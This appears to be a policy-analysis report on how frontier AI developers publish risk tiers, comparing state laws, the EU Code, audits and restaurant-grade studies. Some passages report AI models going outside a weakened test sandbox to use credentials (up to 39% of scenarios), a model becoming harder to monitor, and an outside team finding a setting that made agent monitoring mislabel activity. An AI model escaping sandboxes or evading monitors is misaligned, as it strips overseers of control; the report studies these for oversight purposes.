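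A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. This makes its published promises more credible, but promising more also gives it more ways to break the law. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that agencies should be able to set standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them.

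New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Late amendments brought it closer to California's law and let a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Those rules could still change how much detail developers have to give. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The original bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but neither New York nor California kept such a requirement (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

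The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on risk tiers. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The July 2025 version requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for the main dangers, based chiefly on what a model can do, and to include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories send a full report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but they publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A company can therefore follow the Code's rules on tiers without telling customers which tier its model is in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The Code allows some exceptions to this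 requirement.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American state law that requires an outside audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from 1 January 2028 developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed also has rules on what auditors can see and on publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

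| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Category | Framework | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Optional | Published | Not required, but large developers must report how far outsiders took part |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Appears optional, as in California | Published | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Tiers required for the main risks, but not always public | Sent to the AI Office, sometimes with a public summary | Independent evaluation, with exceptions |
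| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Appears optional | Published | Annual compliance audit |

None of these rules gives outsiders a common scale for ranking all developers, because each company still defines its own categories. The state laws could also change. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government's opposition to state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it.

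### What an audit can catch

In the false-report example, an audit raises q, the chance of detection. If q rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the most a developer would spend to reach the class honestly would rise from 3 to the full 10.

An audit does less to curb lenient grades if it only checks whether a company followed its own framework, as an Illinois audit may largely do. Such an audit could catch a developer that promised to test its filters every week but tested them every month, but it would pass a developer that had promised only one test a year. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to securities law, in which the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge what is good or bad.

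The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which may hope to be hired again. If the auditor ignored half of the false claims it found, q in the example would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the most a developer would spend honestly from 10 to 6.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws must register. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the same company in the previous 12 months. They can also seek a government credential. Developers may still buy an audit because it can help reduce their legal liability.

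Nine days later, Newsom ordered the state to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing credentialed verifiers inside frontier AI companies. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November, California recommended further legislation, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers. State standards would address lenient self-grading more directly than an audit can, because a developer could no longer pass by setting itself an easy target.

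### Assessors inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model through the same kind of remote access as customers, so they can't see whether the developer's own monitoring works. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee and usually work in the developer's offices.

There have been two trials. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made the monitoring software mislabel an agent's activity, which made it much less likely to be checked. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, though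 they could not query the model involved.

These trials show that outsiders with access can find faults that a published tier would not reveal, and that a developer may repair a fault quickly once someone points it out. They are weaker evidence about spending, because they don't show that the prospect of an assessment made either company spend more beforehand.

Dario Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators and giving them ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman has promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI.

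Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what to tell the public about a review: nothing, that it took place, a summary of the findings, or a detailed report with the evidence. They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Amodei has proposed similar limits on redaction. A developer could remove material that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or a security risk, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

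Earlier arrangements gave developers more control. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the report on the Hugging Face incident, except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. METR's wider report on frontier risks, which drew on the trial at Anthropic, left out some context without marking every omission.

Some agreements might also let a developer block publication of a review's findings, while the public still learns that the review took place. Charnock and colleagues think this could persuade more developers to take part, though it would let them hide bad results. By the unravelling argument, this drawback might be smaller than it looks, because if developers with good findings publish them, attentive readers will suspect any developer that doesn't. But if the review is secret, readers can't distinguish a developer that blocked its report from one that never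 had a review.

A published summary could include a standard rating, so that readers could compare developers over time. Outsiders would then rate the quality of a developer's safeguards, and the developer could get a better rating only by persuading evaluators who had tested its systems. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt and by when. Outsiders could check these commitments against later reports, which they can't do with a tier alone.

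### Objections to publication and outside access

Developers worry that detailed reports would help attackers. A description of how a company monitors its models could help people, or even a misaligned model, evade the monitoring. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reply that developers can publish general summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties. This reduces the security risk, but customers who see only a summary can't tell a strong safeguard from a slightly weaker one, so pressure to improve it would have to come from the regulators or third parties who see the details.

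The same approach can protect some trade secrets. A report on how much computing power a company devotes to its own research could reveal its strategy and push competitors to speed up their own research. The company could publish rounded figures or delay publication. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets if they keep the full text for five years and describe and justify the redaction as fully as they can without defeating its purpose. Evaluators embedded in a company would learn much more than readers of a report, but the company could supervise them, restrict what they take away and make them wait before joining a competitor. With strict enough rules, they might be less of a risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor at once.

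Legal risk is harder to remove. Courts can order a company to hand over an outside review, as a federal court did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. A developer that volunteers for scrutiny may therefore create evidence against itself that it could have avoided by refusing. Compulsory audits at least remove that advantage of refusing. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the developer about a court order and to seek confidential treatment, but they can't guarantee that a court will grant it. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would give little assurance.

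Audits can become a formality. A developer that knows the date of an audit can tidy its records and prepare its staff, and money spent on paperwork may not make any model safer. Continuous access or unannounced visits would make this harder, as would letting evaluators attack the safeguards instead of only reading about them. But unannounced visits are expensive to organise, and few organisations have the expertise to do this work.

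Stricter legal standards might not solve the problem. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. An outdated rule could make developers spend money on safeguards that no longer matter. But if the law lets developers set the standards, they can choose ones that cost them very little.

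## What happened to quality and safety where grades were published in other markets?

Restaurants in Los Angeles County could not set their own standards. County inspectors had scored their hygiene for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display a grade in the window. From 16 January 1998, inspectors issued a card after every inspection, showing an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s, or the numerical score if it was below 70.

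The main change was therefore that customers could see the result, so Los Angeles is a good place to look for the effect of publication itself.

### Hygiene scores after the grade cards

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average score rose from about 75 to about 90, but much of the rise came from changes in the scoring rules. After allowing for those changes, Jin and Leslie estimate that compulsory grade cards raised scores by 4.40 points, or 5.3 per cent. In cities within the county that had not yet adopted the rule, restaurants could choose whether to show their card, and scores rose by 3.25 points.

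The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Every restaurant inspected after 16 January received a card, so the estimate comes mostly from comparing scores before and after that date, and the county changed its scoring rules again two months later. Jin and Leslie also had no data on what restaurants spent on cleaning, repairs or training.

Hygiene grade cards may have given restaurants a financial reason to spend more on hygiene. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and by 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. The average restaurant took about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in roughly $13,000 more in sales than a B. But a restaurant that raised its score from 80 to 89 kept the same card.

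Restaurant scores bunched at the grade thresholds, as the theory predicts. Jin and Leslie found a large spike at exactly 90 and a much smaller one at 80. They think it more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short than that restaurants stopped improving once they expected an A. A single violation could lower a score by 5 points, so few restaurants could have aimed for exactly 90.

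Scores could have risen because inspectors became more lenient, not because kitchens became cleaner. To check, Jin and Leslie looked at building defects, such as poor ventilation or walls in bad repair, which an inspector would find hard to ignore because the next inspector would see them too. These violations fell by about 19 per cent. This is the study's best evidence of investment, since fixing a wall or a ventilation system costs money and lasts longer than a tidy-up on inspection day.

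*Fudging the nudge* (2012), a study of restaurant grading by Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, also found widespread grade inflation in San Diego. In New York, it found that inspectors scored so inconsistently that the grades were unreliable.

### Did fewer people fall ill?

Jin and Leslie also counted hospital admissions for digestive illnesses that people nearly always catch from food. In 1998 these admissions fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles County but rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. In their main estimate, compulsory grade cards reduced such admissions by 20 per cent.

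This became the best-known result in disclosure research. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after the paper came out. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the result in 61 per cent of the adoption debates they identified.

Ho and his co-authors had accepted the Los Angeles finding and planned to use hospital admissions to measure the effect of a grading scheme they had designed for Seattle. They found that admissions varied too much from year to year to show even a 20 per cent effect reliably. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and decades of reports on confirmed illnesses.

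The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state shortly before the period Jin and Leslie studied. Contamination at one large egg farm appears to have been the major cause, and egg producers responded with testing and vaccination. Salmonella accounted for 61 per cent of the food-related admissions in Jin and Leslie's data, so the end of the outbreak could easily look like an effect of the grades. Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, had a similar decline.

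| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the method showed an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

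They also found a flaw in the original equation, which imposed the same trend on food-related and other digestive illnesses outside Los Angeles, although one was falling and the other rising. Once they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero.

The zero estimate does not rule out a modest benefit, because its margin of error runs from a fall in admissions of about 18 per cent to a rise of about 22 per cent. The result also depends on which areas and illnesses are included. When Ho and colleagues compared against the whole of the rest of California and kept Jin and Leslie's list of illnesses, the corrected estimate for 1995 to 1999 was still a fall of about 18 per cent. It shrank to about 10 per cent, and was no longer statistically significant, when they added campylobacter, another common cause of food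 poisoning.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, reporting that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the reply still left out the outbreak's peak in 1994. When they added two earlier years of data, they found no evidence of an effect. Grades in Los Angeles might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too, which would hide a real benefit. But such spillover would also undermine Jin and Leslie's original design, which compared neighbouring cities within the county.

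Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the hygiene scores or revenue figures, so the evidence that restaurants responded to the cards still stands. There is only weak evidence that fewer people fell ill.

### Grades that restaurants could hide

In the Los Angeles County cities where displaying grade cards was voluntary, revenue at restaurants with an A rose by only 3.3 per cent, and Jin and Leslie could not detect a difference between grades. They suggest that customers assumed a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet, so a restaurant with a B could choose not to display its card.

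Hygiene scores in these cities rose anyway. Restaurants may have been preparing for compulsory display, which took effect in most of the cities within a year. If so, the prospect of a disclosure rule can raise effort before the rule applies, and the results from these cities are weak evidence of what restaurants would do if display stayed voluntary permanently.

Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary restaurant grades from A to D in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) used inspections from 2007 to 2013 and found that only 58 per cent of inspections after the change led to a grade online. If disclosure had unravelled, with better restaurants publishing their grades to avoid being taken for worse ones, only the worst would have withheld theirs.

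How prominently a grade appears also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with San Francisco and the customer review website Yelp. When Yelp began showing official hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy fell by 12 per cent at low-scoring restaurants compared with the others. An explicit warning on those restaurants' pages reduced intentions to buy by a further 9 per cent, although the underlying information was the same. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive a second one. They may have cleaned up, but leniency by the city's inspectors, who decided which restaurants qualified for a warning, could also explain part of this result.

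### Hospitals that choose their patients

A restaurant can get a better grade only by improving its kitchen or getting a lenient inspector, while a hospital can also improve its published results by treating healthier patients.

Suppose a hospital operates on 100 heart patients a year. Ninety have a 2 per cent risk of dying, and ten sicker patients have a 20 per cent risk. The hospital's expected death rate is 3.8 per cent. If it turns away the ten sickest patients, the rate falls to 2 per cent, though its surgeons are no better. Report cards usually adjust for how ill the patients are, which weakens the incentive to turn away the sickest, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see warning signs that the adjustment misses.

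David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite studied whether hospitals chose healthier patients for heart surgery after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for it. They compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients in other states, and found that hospitals did. Ho and colleagues cite the study for its conclusion that this selection meant publishing the death rates left society worse off. The study's main weakness is that only two states published results, so other changes in those states at the same time could have affected the comparison.

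AI developers can also be selective, for example by choosing the tests on which their safeguards do best or keeping their most capable model for internal use. But refusing a suspicious customer may make everyone safer, whereas a very sick patient may die if a hospital turns them away. A rating of safeguards should therefore give developers credit for refusing dangerous customers but not for avoiding difficult tests.

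### Appliances, cars and drinking water

The American Energy Star label, which is pass-or-fail, has an effect much like that of the line at 90. Sébastien Houde found that refrigerator manufacturers offered many models that only just qualified. James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found the same pattern in cars. Where a small difference in official fuel economy meant a large difference in tax, ratings clustered just on the favourable side of the tax threshold.

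Bunching at a threshold is strong evidence that producers know where it is and care about it, but much weaker evidence about average quality, because the same products might have been more or less efficient under an exact score. A manufacturer near the threshold may also choose the cheapest change that raises its official rating, even if that change does little for efficiency on the road.

Drinking water is an unusual case because customers cannot easily change supplier. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied water systems in Massachusetts after federal law required suppliers to send customers yearly reports on contaminants and violations. Larger systems, which had to mail the reports directly to customers, committed fewer violations afterwards. Fear of losing customers is unlikely to explain the drop, so complaints, political pressure or embarrassment may have mattered more. However, suppliers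 take many of their own samples, and they could record fewer violations by choosing when to sample, without making the water cleaner.

Information does not always change what producers do. Jin and Leslie cite research by Tasneem Chipty and Ann Dryden Witte on free referral agencies, which give parents information about the quality and prices of local child care. The presence of an agency did not affect the quality of care. Jin and Leslie expected restaurant grades to have a larger effect, partly because restaurants under the compulsory rule could not choose whether or how to present the result.

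### An experiment with AI systems of hidden quality

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose among AI systems when some are much worse than they look. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions in three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents.

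Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time, and bad ones, which economists call lemons, 15 per cent of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group.

Without disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score, which was low for two thirds of the lemons but high for the rest. With full disclosure, they saw a score for the quality of the system's training data as well, which identified every lemon. The researchers tested full disclosure only when nine in ten systems were lemons, and on 30 people, compared with 50 in each of the other six groups.

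The accuracy score worked much like a broad category, because a low score always meant a lemon but a high score could mean either kind of system. The value of a high score depended on how many lemons there were, as the table shows. Its second and third columns follow from the experiment's settings, and the last column gives the measured result.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a high-scoring system is a lemon | Expected accuracy from picking any high-scoring system | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with partial disclosure |
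|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1 in 3 | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 3 in 4 | 34% | 0.3, not statistically significant |

The researchers assumed that people working alone would be right about 55 per cent of the time. On that assumption, it made sense to rely on a high-scoring system when three or six of the systems were lemons, but not when nine were. Participants in the market with nine lemons still continued to hand over many decisions.

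Partial disclosure helped people who used AI choose better systems, but it did not make people use AI more often. Full disclosure helped more, adding about three correct answers per ten decisions compared with no disclosure. But participants who could identify a good system with certainty still delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions to AI. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI.

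The researchers fixed the quality of every system and the cost of using one, so sellers in this market could not invest in quality and the experiment measured only adoption. Accuracy scores moved demand away from the low-scoring lemons, and a real seller that lost customers this way would have a reason to improve. But a third of the lemons had the same high score as the good systems, so a seller could have won customers by raising the visible score alone.

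Participants also learned after every decision whether the answer was right, and a wrong answer affected only the person who had chosen the system. Neither is true of the severe harms that AI developers' tiers describe.

### How these markets differ from frontier AI

| Market | Who assigns the grade | How often outsiders see harm | Producers | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurants | County inspectors | Thousands of confirmed food-borne illnesses a year, from all sources | About 20,000 | Mostly customers |
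| Heart surgery | State authorities | Regularly, as patient deaths | Many hospitals | Patients |
| Appliances and cars | Manufacturers test under official rules | Energy bills are visible, but damage from pollution is hard to trace | Several large manufacturers with many models | Buyers pay for energy, and the public bears the pollution |
| Drinking water | Suppliers test against official standards | Regular tests, though illness is hard to trace | Many, but usually one in each area | Customers, who cannot easily leave |
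| AI experiment | Researchers | After every decision | Ten simulated systems | The participant |
| Frontier AI | Mostly the developer | Very rarely for catastrophic harm | About a dozen with published safety policies | Often people who are not customers |

It is very hard to learn whether a grade works when the harm it is meant to prevent is rare. Suppose twelve AI developers each had a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance of five years without a disaster would be about 74 per cent. If reporting led every developer to do enough safety work to halve its risk, that chance would rise to about 86 per cent. Five years without a disaster would be likely either way, so outsiders could learn little from them about the effect of reporting. Economists still disagree about whether restaurant grades reduced illness in Los Angeles, even though Los Angeles had more than 3,000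 laboratory-confirmed cases of salmonella and campylobacter a year in the late 1990s.

Researchers will have to rely on other measures of AI safety, such as how well safeguards resist attack. Los Angeles shows why this is risky, because nobody could have distinguished lenient scoring from cleaner kitchens from the scores alone. An AI weakness that several independent teams can reproduce would be as hard to overlook as the building violations were.

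The small number of AI developers also makes the effect of reporting hard to measure. Jin and Leslie could average over thousands of restaurants, so one new chef or one bad month made little difference. With a dozen developers, a new chief executive or a security incident at one of them could affect the average more than any reporting rule. A report of high capability might also push rival developers to build something more dangerous, whereas a restaurant's A grade doesn't have that effect on its neighbours.

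### What carries over to AI developers

The response of Los Angeles restaurants supports the claim that publishing a grade can change what producers do, even when someone was already measuring quality. But restaurants could earn better grades by cleaning their kitchens, and better grades brought them more customers. The finding therefore applies best to classes that measure safeguards, such as Anthropic's ASLs, and only if customers or others reward developers for a better class. It gives little reason to expect the same effect from OpenAI's High and Critical classes, which measure capability alone.

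Bunching at thresholds should also appear in any category that developers can influence, since it appeared in grades for kitchens, refrigerators and cars despite different graders and kinds of reward. Lenient grading is a greater danger for AI than for restaurants, because a developer that grades its own model has far more to gain from a generous decision than a restaurant inspector does. Los Angeles inspectors had no financial stake in the restaurants they visited, as far as anyone has shown, yet many seem to have raised scores that fell just short of a higher grade.

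The size of these effects, such as the 5.3 per cent rise in hygiene scores, cannot be converted into a rise in AI developers' safety budgets, partly because none of these studies measured spending. Developers may also respond more slowly than restaurants did. The full effect on hygiene scores appeared by the second quarter of 1998, but a restaurant can fix a sink in a day, while a developer may need months of research to build a new safeguard.

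Pressure from buyers is also likely to be weaker for the worst risks. Diners avoid dirty restaurants because they don't want to get ill themselves, but a company that buys an AI model to write software has much less to fear from a biological weapon that another customer builds with it. For reporting to raise spending on such risks, more of the pressure will probably have to come from regulators, insurers, courts or the developers' own staff. The Massachusetts water suppliers are the most encouraging precedent because they improved their records even though their customers couldn't switch to another supplier.

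## Does frontier developers' reporting meet the conditions in the models?

Frontier developers' reports meet few of the conditions in the models. Developers usually publish test results beside the class, they give few figures for what they spend on safety, and each company defines its own classes. For example, on 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and placed both in its Critical class for cybersecurity.

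### The newest reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the Critical rating alongside results from tests of how well the model resists misuse and stays within its authorised limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for each class, including one set for High biological capability and another for Critical. Both GPT-6.2 models are rated High in biology and chemistry. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), only Astra, the more powerful of the two, was also rated High for its ability to help improve AI systems. Interia's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that a version for everyday chat followed on 23 November with the same three ratings as Astra.

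Anthropic classifies models by their capability for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of CB-2.

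Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one of his regular reviews of system cards, reports that Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.2 out of CB-2 and its second cybersecurity tier. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that METR, Frontier Design and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model before release.

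| Date | Developer and model | Category reported | What it measures | Who assigned it | What else the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, as a precaution | Safeguards | Anthropic | Test results in a system card |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Capability | OpenAI | Test results in a system card |
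| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, not CB-2; misalignment risk low | Capability; remaining risk | Anthropic, after tests by METR | Results of cybersecurity and misuse tests |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Capability | OpenAI | Test results, and evidence that the model had become harder to monitor |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1, not CB-2; misalignment risk low | Capability; remaining risk | Anthropic, after some outside tests | Areas where the model did worse than its predecessor |
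| 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Assessment against Critical and Tracked Capability Levels | Capability | Google | A separate safety and security report |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not CB-2; misalignment risk low | Capability; remaining risk | Anthropic, after tests by three outside bodies | Rates of escape from a test environment |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry and in self-improvement | Capability | OpenAI | Results of the tests for each class |
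| 23 November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT | The same as GPT-6.2 Astra | Capability | OpenAI | Changes in refusals and in resistance to misuse |

The table leaves out Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. A transparency index, described below, compares them with the others on a common scale.

### Which conditions hold

| Condition | Prediction that needs it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
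| The report changes what outsiders believe | Any effect of reporting on spending | Unknown |
| Safety spending can move a developer into a better class | Developers just below a threshold do more | Unmet for most classes |
| A higher class brings extra duties | Developers hold models back to stay below a threshold | Met |
| Outsiders can see safety spending | Reports replace costly signals | Mostly unmet |
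| A class changes scrutiny or sales | Reports redirect outside pressure | Unknown |
| Classes mean the same at every company | Customers and rivals can rank developers | Unmet |
| Safety work is cheaper for developers in the more dangerous class | Reports raise average spending | Unknown |
| Outsiders see only the class | A category creates different incentives from an exact score | Unmet |

### Do outsiders learn anything new?

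OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out the first Critical rating, which gave outsiders more than three weeks' notice. By November, they had good reason to expect the same rating for Astra's successor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he had expected both the gain in cybersecurity and the capabilities behind the High rating for self-improvement, though he praised OpenAI for admitting those capabilities.

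In the earlier example where scrutiny rose steadily with suspicion, the effect of a report was proportional to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the prior belief in low risk. If outsiders had put the chance of a Critical rating at 50 per cent in August and 98 per cent in November, the November report would have had less than a tenth of the effect of the August one.

But one specialist's expectations don't show what most customers believed. A bank manager who had never read a system card might have learned a great deal from the November rating. Nobody appears to have measured outsiders' beliefs before and after a report, so it is unknown whether reporting meets this condition.

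Outsiders must also believe the report. A developer's declaration that a model is Critical is fairly credible, because the developer then accepts tighter controls on it. Readers have more reason to check a finding that a model is below a threshold, since the developer avoids those controls. Mowshowitz checked three such findings by Anthropic for Mythos 5.2. He agreed with the one on CB-2, tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was low, and rejected the one on automated AI research.

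That last dispute depends on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic believed that its staff's use of Mythos 5.2 did not double the speed. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, though with a more advanced internal model. Mowshowitz cites a point estimate of 1.88, with a 95 per cent range from 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 re-estimates came out at 2 or more. Readers told only that the speed-up was below the threshold would not know how close the judgement was.

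### Classification as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

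A precautionary class contains some models that crossed the line and others that did not. Suppose 20 of 100 models have crossed it, but tests can prove this for only 12. Tests can also prove that 50 of the other 80 have not crossed it. The results for the remaining 38 models are ambiguous.

| Rule for the higher class | Models in the higher class | Share of them over the line | Models over the line in the lower class |
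|---|---|---|---|
| Only if tests prove a crossing | 12 | 100% | 8 |
| Unless tests rule a crossing out | 50 | 40% | 0 |
| Unless tests rule it out, with weaker tests that clear only 40 models | 60 | 33% | 0 |

Precaution makes the lower class more trustworthy but the higher class less informative. In the earlier example, outsiders scrutinised a developer if the chance of high risk was at least 40 per cent. They would scrutinise 12 models and miss 8 dangerous ones under the proof rule, but would scrutinise 50 models, including all 20 dangerous ones, under precaution. If the tests cleared only 40 models, however, the higher class would contain 60, of which only a third would be dangerous. Outsiders would then scrutinise none of them, and the higher class would bring no protection beyond the developer's own safeguards.

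Anthropic's tests may be moving in this direction. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3 but argued that the process behind such decisions was breaking down. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz adds that the autonomy tests had become too easy to distinguish one new model from another. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as passing every threshold that it had treated earlier models as passing. For the remaining thresholds, it relied on Opus 5's similarity to Mythos, which had not passed them. When a developer bases a new model's classification on those of older models, any doubt about the older classifications also applies to the new one.

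How much information a precautionary classification loses depends on what the class measures. Anthropic had put the ASL-3 protections in place for Opus 4, so the label was accurate about safeguards even though the model's capability was uncertain. OpenAI's High rating describes capability, so when OpenAI assigns it as a precaution, readers cannot tell whether the model has that capability.

Developers can avoid some of this loss by saying which kind of judgement they made. OpenAI first said publicly that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, and later said that it did. Anthropic's wording makes the difference easier to miss. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 "has" CB-1 capabilities but said that it would "treat" Opus 5.5 as having them.

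A precautionary class could also show that a developer is careful, if a careless developer would not pay for the protections that come with the higher class. Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic activated ASL-3, so the choice probably had a real cost. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same biological safeguards it had already built for two earlier models. Once a company has the safeguards, even a careless one might choose the higher class to look responsible.

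### Can spending earn a better class?

Spending on safeguards cannot move a model out of OpenAI's Critical class, and Anthropic now uses its ASLs only for protections it already maintains. The threshold model predicts extra effort from developers just below the threshold for a higher class. That prediction applies to few cases here, because developers cannot aim for a safeguard class that nobody has defined.

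Anthropic's ratings of remaining risk might reward spending on safety, because better safeguards should lower the risk. But the ratings for its Mythos models have not followed one of the company's main measurements. For that measurement, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment that a model should not leave) and recorded how often each model used files or credentials placed outside it.

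| Model | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk | Scenarios in which the model went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Very low | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Low | 21% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Low | 3.1% |

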